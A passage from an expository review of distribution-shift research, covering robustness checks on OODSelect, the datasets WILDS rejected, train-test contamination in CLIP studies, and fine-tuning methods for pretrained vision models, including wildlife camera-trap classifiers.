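With thousands of examples to choose from, a search could find a reversal in noise. Salaudeen and colleagues guard against this by searching with 60% of the models, tuning with another 20% and reporting correlations only for the last 20%. They also tried choosing subsets with some families of networks and testing them on others. This changed the strength of the correlations, but the X-ray reversal remained.

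They compared the subsets with simpler selections as well:

- Random subsets of the X-rays kept a clearly positive correlation at all but the smallest sizes.
- The images least like the training data, as judged by the pretrained model CLIP, often had a positive correlation too, so unfamiliar looks alone don't explain the reversal.
- The examples that most models got wrong usually had a correlation near zero.

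Separately chosen subsets of different sizes also overlapped more than random subsets would. Together, these checks make it unlikely that the reversals arose by chance from the particular models used.

The evidence is weaker for two of the test sets, PACS and hospital 5. Salaudeen and colleagues report that using rank correlations does not change their conclusions, but the largest subsets of both test sets have positive rank correlations. At hospital 5, a smaller subset of 15,000 patches shows a clear reversal, with a rank correlation of −0.71. On PACS, the rank correlation is below −0.3 only for the subset size of 20 sketches.

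Label errors are harder to rule out. In a yes-or-no task, a model that reads a mislabeled X-ray correctly is marked wrong, so better models score lower on mislabeled examples. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the near-zero correlation on the most misclassified examples rules out general difficulty, including label noise. But for X-rays, this correlation is exactly zero up to 1,000 images, probably because nearly every model gets all of them wrong, leaving no differences to correlate. At 7,500 images, the correlation is −0.44.

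Results from vision-language models are some evidence against label errors as the explanation. When Salaudeen and colleagues used such models without training them on these datasets, the correlations on the selected examples were positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. Label errors should have penalized the better vision-language models too. A shortcut learned from the training domains would explain the difference, though Salaudeen and colleagues warn that the result doesn't prove that these models are robust.

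All these checks vary the models or the selection rule, and none tests the result on new examples. OODSelect produces a list of images but no rule for recognizing similar ones, so a hospital can't use it to tell whether a new patient belongs to the affected group.

### Groups without recorded labels

Some training methods try to infer groups that nobody has recorded. Koh and colleagues mention methods that cluster similar examples and treat each cluster as a group, and others that give more weight to examples with a high loss. Clusters may follow whatever varies most, which on tissue slides could be stain instead of cancer type. An example may have a high loss because the model does poorly on its group or because its label is wrong.

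A model can also learn about its domain from the unlabeled data it receives. Photos from one camera share a background and an angle, and Koh and colleagues cite a study in which using these shared features improved performance considerably.

Şimşek and colleagues' confusion score also divides a test set without metadata. It separates images with a feature that points to one wrong class, such as a sea background that points to "ship", from images whose features weakly suggest several classes. Averaging several networks helped with the second group.

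Choosing groups is difficult even when the labels exist. On CivilComments, Koh and colleagues trained a model to balance toxic and harmless comments. Among the harmless comments, it did worst on those that mention Black people, with 72% accuracy. When they then trained models on groups defined by toxicity and mentions of Black people, accuracy improved slightly on comments that mention Black people but fell on some other groups, such as harmless comments that mention LGBTQ people.

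### The datasets that WILDS left out

WILDS includes only datasets with large drops, but Koh and colleagues also report on candidates that they rejected. Besides the BDD100K driving photos, these were:

| Data | What the model predicts | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York stop-and-frisk records | whether a stopped pedestrian has a weapon | race, borough | large differences between groups, but not because of the shift |
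| ENCODE | where a protein binds to DNA | type of cell | large drops in some splits, but unreliable comparisons |
| Amazon reviews | star rating | later years | drop of at most 1.1 points |
| Amazon reviews | star rating | product category | drop of 7.8 points on clothing and 2.0 on pet supplies, but little on most others |
| Yelp reviews | star rating | later years | drop of at most about 3 points |
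| Yelp reviews | star rating | user | little more variation than chance would produce |

The stop-and-frisk data show that a large gap between groups need not come from a distribution shift. Koh and colleagues set a threshold at which the model found 60% of all weapons, then measured what share of the people it flagged had one. The share was 36.2% for white pedestrians but 13.5% for Black pedestrians. Training only on stops of Black pedestrians gave 13.1%, so a lack of data about them did not explain the low share. Black and Hispanic people made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues suspect that the records for some groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing. They oppose stop-and-frisk and used the data only as an example.

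On Yelp, average accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 56.0% for the user at the 10th percentile. Each user had only 25 test reviews, so even if every user were equally easy to predict, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 60.1%. Some of the 18-point gap on the Amazon dataset, which WILDS does include, must also be chance variation between users.

The Amazon categories show the opposite error, in which comparing a model's accuracy on its training categories with its accuracy on a new category hides a harmful shift. A model trained on four categories, including books and electronics, scored 75.4% on those categories and 75.2% on clothing, while a model trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0% on clothing. The shift lowered the first model's accuracy on clothing by almost eight points, but its own two scores were nearly equal because clothing reviews are easier to classify.

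The DNA data did have a harmful shift. For the protein MAX, average precision was 68.3 on cell types seen in training and 45.0 on liver cells. A model trained on liver cells scored 57.6, so about 11 points of the drop came from liver cells being harder to predict and 13 from the shift. Koh and colleagues rejected this split partly because liver was the only tissue taken directly from a donor, while the other cells were all long-lived laboratory lines. They also tried using each cell type as the test domain in turn. For the second protein, JUND, training was unstable. Models trained on several cell types did worse than models trained on one, even on familiar data, so a method for handling shift could not fix the problem.

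These rejections make WILDS a better test of methods, but they also mean that its ten performance drops can't be used to estimate how often shifts hurt performance. Adding the rejected datasets would not give a reliable rate either, because Koh and colleagues looked for datasets where they expected performance to drop, and they left out the DNA data even though it showed drops. To estimate the rate, researchers would need to fix a list of shifts in advance and report every result. Folktables comes close for census data, because it covers every US state and year from 2014 to 2018, whether or not accuracy falls between them.

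### One hospital as the test set

Even when a shift is known to hurt performance, the size of the drop depends on which domains are in the test set. The table shows how much this matters in the DNA experiments, giving average precision for MAX with each cell type in turn as the test domain.

| Test cell type | Trained on other cell types | Trained on the same cell type | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
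| Liver | 38.5 | 57.6 | 19.1 |
| K562 | 63.6 | 75.9 | 12.3 |
| HCT116 | 69.4 | 74.5 | 5.1 |
| GM12878 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 2.9 |
| A549 | 65.0 | 67.5 | 2.5 |
| H1-hESC | 61.7 | 64.1 | 2.4 |
| HeLa-S3 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 2.4 |
| HepG2 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |

Testing only on liver would show a serious shift, while testing only on HepG2 would show none. The standard deviation of the scores in the second column is about 11 points across cell types but averages 2 points across repeated runs on the same split. Error bars from repeated runs therefore leave out most of the uncertainty about performance on a new domain.

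Camelyon17 has the same problem because it has only one test hospital. Its 85,054 test patches allow a precise estimate of accuracy on that hospital's ten slides but provide little information about accuracy at other hospitals. The original collection has 950 more slides without tumor annotations, but they come from the same five hospitals. An earlier study of a similar dataset trained on one hospital and tested on the others. This shows better how much results vary between hospitals, but with only one training hospital, a model can't learn from differences between hospitals.

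## How large pretrained models perform on these benchmarks

As with language models, it is hard to know what is new to an image model pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images. If such a model does well on sketches, it may be able to recognize objects in a style it hasn't seen, or it may have trained on many sketches.

### CLIP

OpenAI's *CLIP*, released in 2021, learned from 400 million images and the text paired with them online. One network turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, and a second turns a text $t$ into a list $g(t)$ of the same length. The model was trained to pick which of 32,768 text snippets belonged to a given image, so it learned to give matching images and texts similar lists.

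To classify a photo, CLIP needs only the names of the classes. The user puts each name into a sentence $t_k$, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the class whose sentence is most similar to the photo:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t_k)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(t_k)\rVert}.$$

This is called *zero-shot* classification, because it uses no labeled examples from the task.

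CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy zero-shot and was far more accurate under distribution shift. On ImageNet-R, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scores 36.1%, while one of the smaller CLIP models scores 69.2%. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. Years of work on training methods had produced no comparable gains on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

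OpenAI argued that zero-shot scores are more representative of real performance, because a model that never trained on a benchmark can't exploit its quirks. To test this, they fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10%, but average accuracy on seven shifted test sets did not improve. This supports their point about ImageNet's quirks but doesn't show that the shifted images were unfamiliar to CLIP.

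### Five possible causes

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of its effective robustness (its accuracy on shifted data beyond what its ImageNet accuracy predicts): the number of training images, the kind of images, the text used in training, the text prompts used in classification, and the training objective of matching images with their text.

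Taori and colleagues' experiments with random subsets of ImageNet had already ruled out the number of images as the explanation for CLIP's effective robustness. To test the role of text, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photos. They trained one model to match these photos with their texts, and another to predict the photos' class labels. Both models followed roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the image-text model from OpenAI's text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

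They then removed most of the text from a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr images, on which CLIP training does produce robustness. They first trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions.

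The last two possible causes did not explain the robustness either. Changing the prompts sometimes raised effective robustness, but only as much as mixing in random guesses would have. Other methods that learn by matching pairs gained little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet.

The remaining explanation was the kind of images used for training. The models in these experiments were much less accurate than OpenAI's, so this conclusion assumes that the same trends hold for stronger models. "The training distribution" is also a broad explanation. Web images could help because they show objects in more varied surroundings, or because they include the same kinds of pictures as the test sets.

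### Removing near-copies of the test images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested a narrow version of the second possibility. They used LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with captions, and measured the similarity of two images by comparing the lists of numbers a CLIP model gives them. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had a near-duplicate in LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. A LAION-trained model's accuracy rose with similarity, from 35% on the sketches least like anything in its training data to 69% on those with a near-identical counterpart there.

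To measure the effect, they removed training images and trained new models from scratch:

1. They reduced LAION to about 200 million images by deleting duplicates within it, and added ImageNet's training photos.
2. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet photo.
3. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that photo was.

The remaining data were no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. The first row of the table shows OpenAI's model of the same design. All figures are accuracies in percent.

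| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million images | 63.4 | 56.0 | 44.1 | 31.4 | 69.2 | 42.3 |
| LAION and ImageNet | 68.7 | 59.7 | 44.0 | 23.3 | 72.9 | 50.2 |
| The same, minus 8.3 million images close to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3 | 59.5 | 44.1 | 22.7 | 69.4 | 44.8 |
| The same, minus 12.4 million images close to any of the six test sets | 68.1 | 58.6 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 67.9 | 44.1 |

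After the removal, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be expected to score about 14%, so CLIP kept about 85% of its advantage on sketches.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that the size and variety of the data had led CLIP to learn more general features. But they removed only training images that closely resembled a particular test image. If the test image is a sketch of a dog, this removes similar sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of many other things. They acknowledged this and left open whether CLIP could combine photos of dogs with sketches of cats to recognize a sketched dog.

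### Removing a whole style

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) names the two problems. *Sample contamination* means the training data contain copies or near-copies of test images. *Domain contamination* means they contain other images from the test domain, such as different sketches in a similar style. Domain generalization, as PACS defines it, allows neither. The 2023 experiment had dealt with sample contamination but not domain contamination, and at least 6.4% of its most heavily filtered training set still consisted of drawings, paintings and similar pictures.

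Removing a whole style from 200 million images requires a classifier for style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labeled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep fine texture, as photos do. Renditions, such as sketches and paintings, have flat or simplified texture. Ambiguous images included collages, pictures that were mostly text, and other mixed cases.

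They then trained several classifiers on 13,000 of these images and set the thresholds so that 98% of the images a classifier accepted in a validation sample were correct. At this strict threshold, the classifier they chose for natural images found only 41% of those in the sample, but it still accepted 57 million images overall, which they called LAION-Natural. A second classifier found 16 million renditions.

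The test sets needed cleaning too. In ImageNet-R and four of DomainNet's six domains, at least 5% of the images were of the wrong type, either photos in a set of renditions or renditions in a set of photos. Removing these images lowered the accuracy of a model trained only on photos from 22.0% to 17.8% on the rendition test.

The table compares CLIP models trained from scratch on 57 million images each. The natural score averages five cleaned test sets, including ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. The rendition score averages seven, including ImageNet-Sketch and DomainNet's quick drawings.

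| Training data | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The model trained on LAION-Natural, which leaves out renditions, was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample. It did slightly better on natural images, and putting renditions back into the training set restored its accuracy on renditions, so lower general quality can't explain the drop. Renditions made up only 8% to 14% of the random sample by the classifiers' estimates, or roughly 5 to 8 million images. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more photos alone seems unlikely to close the gap.

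Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that training on web data "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". That is fair for most of CLIP's advantage on drawings, but 17.8% accuracy is still far above chance for test sets with hundreds of classes. In another experiment, models trained on more photos needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score, so models do learn something useful about drawings from photos. However, some of the 17.8% may come from non-natural images left in the training data. In a second sample, only 95% of the images that the classifier accepted were natural, so LAION-Natural may contain a few million that are not.

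On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the model trained on LAION-Natural had the same effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered LAION, so CLIP's gains on those sets don't depend on renditions. They may still depend on training photos of household objects at odd angles, but a domain like that is hard to remove from the training data. Even people would struggle to say which web photos belong to ImageNet-A's domain, because its images were chosen for being misclassified by a network.

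### Whether a model works and whether it generalized

A pretrained model's benchmark score can show whether the model works on this kind of data or, separately, whether it generalized from different data.

Someone who wants to sort drawings only needs to know how well a model classifies drawings. Training on millions of other drawings (domain contamination) helps the model do this and is no reason to distrust its score. The score is less trustworthy if the model trained on the test pictures themselves (sample contamination), because it may recognize them without being equally good at new ones. Both kinds of contamination matter when testing whether a model can generalize to a kind of image it hasn't seen, so researchers have to know what was in the training data.

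Large pretrained models may perform poorly on images that are rare on the web, such as those from a new kind of scanner. In an early example from 2021, OpenAI reported that CLIP read printed text well but recognized only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, compared with 99.75% for people. OpenAI attributed this to a lack of such images in CLIP's training data.

The same two questions apply to methods that fine-tune a pretrained model for domain generalization. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) separates the questions by dividing the test images instead of the training data. It gives each image in five DomainBed datasets an alignment score, which indicates how well a pretrained image-text model already connects the image with its label. A threshold on this score divides the images into "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining" parts, and each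 method gets a score on both. A method that does well only on the in-pretraining part probably owes much of its success to pretraining.

Using this score takes far less compute than training new models, but it measures generalization only indirectly. An image can score low because the model never trained on anything similar, because it learned the subject badly, or because the label is wrong. Most of the images with the very lowest scores were mislabeled, so poor results on them are not evidence of poor generalization.

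### Camera traps and satellite images

Camera-trap photos and satellite images are harder for CLIP than ordinary web pictures. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports results for one of OpenAI's 2021 models on two WILDS datasets, iWildCam and FMoW. The iWildCam score is macro F1. For FMoW, the in-distribution score is average accuracy, but the shifted score is accuracy in the worst region, so the difference between the two FMoW columns is not caused by the shift alone.

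| | iWildCam, familiar cameras | iWildCam, new cameras | FMoW, in-distribution average | FMoW, shifted, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 40.2 |
| WiSE-FT, best setting | 44.8 | 33.1 | 69.2 | 42.1 |
| Penalty on changed features | 48.1 | 34.7 | 69.2 | 42.8 |
| SAE-FT | 49.6 | 38.1 | 69.2 | 42.8 |

Without fine-tuning, the model performs poorly on both datasets. Fine-tuning more than triples its score on new cameras and doubles its score on FMoW's worst region. Pretraining still seems to help. The original ERM baseline in WILDS scored 47.0 on familiar cameras, almost the same as the fine-tuned model, but only 31.0 on new ones, where the fine-tuned model scored 35.6. The two studies used different networks and settings, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

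The zero-shot row is also a rough check on difficulty, since both sets of cameras are equally new to a model without task training. The zero-shot model did no worse on the "new" cameras, which suggests that their photos aren't harder and that the fine-tuned model's 12-point drop comes mostly from the shift. This evidence is weak because the scores are so low and the species differ slightly between the two sets.

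None of these methods matched ERM trained with labels from more cameras, which scored 44.0 on new cameras in WILDS 2.0. All the scores in the table come from a 2021 model, so they don't show how a current multimodal model would do.

### What fine-tuning can damage

Fine-tuning can also make a pretrained model less robust. Morelli and colleagues compare methods for the same CLIP model after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The figures are accuracies in percent.

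| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3 | 61.9 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 48.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 44.5 | 49.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Penalty on changed features | 82.8 | 73.9 | 78.6 | 52.4 | 53.1 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 73.9 | 78.5 | 52.6 | 53.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by 13 points on ImageNet and almost 10 on ImageNetV2, but lowered it by about 6 points on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Only 19% of the features active in the original model were still active after fine-tuning.

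WiSE-FT limits the damage from fine-tuning by averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks. A more direct method adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert r - r_0\rVert^2$ to the loss, where $r_0$ and $r$ are the vectors that the original and current networks compute for an image.

Morelli and colleagues propose SAE-FT, a more selective method. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes each image with a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognizable things. Fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken the features that the original model found in an image, but SAE-FT penalizes adding new ones. In one example, the original model mistakes a fire truck for a pickup truck. SAE-FT corrects this by giving more weight to "ladder" and less to "red paint", both of which the original model had already detected.

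SAE-FT is more complex than the simple penalty but performs about the same on ImageNet's shifted sets, averaging 64.6% against 64.5%. The methods differ more on iWildCam, where WiSE-FT and the simple penalty both score below ordinary fine-tuning on new cameras. Staying close to the original model is useful only if that model is good at the task, and on iWildCam it isn't. SAE-FT has the highest score there, but its standard deviation is 1.6 points and StarFT, another recent method, is only one point behind.

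### Wildlife models in a new region

Fine-tuning a model for one region can make it less accurate in another. *WildIng* reports this for models trained on African camera-trap photos and tested on photos from the American Southwest. One of them was CLIP with an *adapter*, a small trainable part added to a frozen network. After training, it was 84.8% accurate on other African photos but 16.2% accurate on the American test set with the less familiar locations. CLIP without camera-trap training was 34.7% accurate on the same test set.

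An adapter trained on the American collection scored 69.1% on it, so harder photos explain at most about 16 points of the 69-point drop. The rest can't all be due to geography, because the African-trained adapter also had to name species that were absent from its training labels. That may be a bigger obstacle than an unfamiliar landscape.

*WildIng* proposes adding written descriptions. A language model describes each species, a vision-language model describes each photo, and the classifier compares these texts as well as the image. The method scored 40.0% on the same American photos, only slightly above the 37.6% of the pretrained model it builds on. Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the species descriptions, falling to 21.3% when a Llama model wrote them instead of ChatGPT.

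In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) reports a more encouraging result from fine-tuning DeepFaune, an open classifier for European wildlife built on a large pretrained image model. Fergus tested the new versions, which cover 28 British classes, on photos from MammalWeb, a citizen-science project. DeepFaune's original classes are coarser (they don't separate red and grey squirrels, for example), so Fergus also scored every model on those classes.

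| | Exact species | Coarser labels | Coarser labels, contributors with no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune v1.5.0 | 56.5% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepFaune-UK v1.2 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| DeepFaune-UK v1.3 (newer base model) | 90.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| SpeciesNet (a global classifier) | 59.0% | 73.4% | 79.1% |

Fine-tuning gave the model the names British users need but did not make it better at telling animals apart at the coarser level. Training on a tenth of the images, about 150 per class, gave about the same accuracy as training on all of them, so most of the ability came from the base model. Red squirrels are one of the main reasons for wanting exact names. No model named any of them correctly, but the test has only three photos of them, all from one sequence, which is too few to judge accuracy reliably.

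Both kinds of contamination also occurred in this study. Fergus found that 1,039 of the 21,640 candidate test images were exact copies of images in the training archive, although the two collections were supposed to be separate. Excluding every sequence with a copy removed the known sample contamination, but other photos from the same cameras could remain. The last column therefore includes only photos from the 26 contributors whose photos had no copies in the archive. The British models did no worse on these photos, so familiar cameras probably hadn't inflated their scores. However, 1,850 photos are too few to detect a difference of one or two points.
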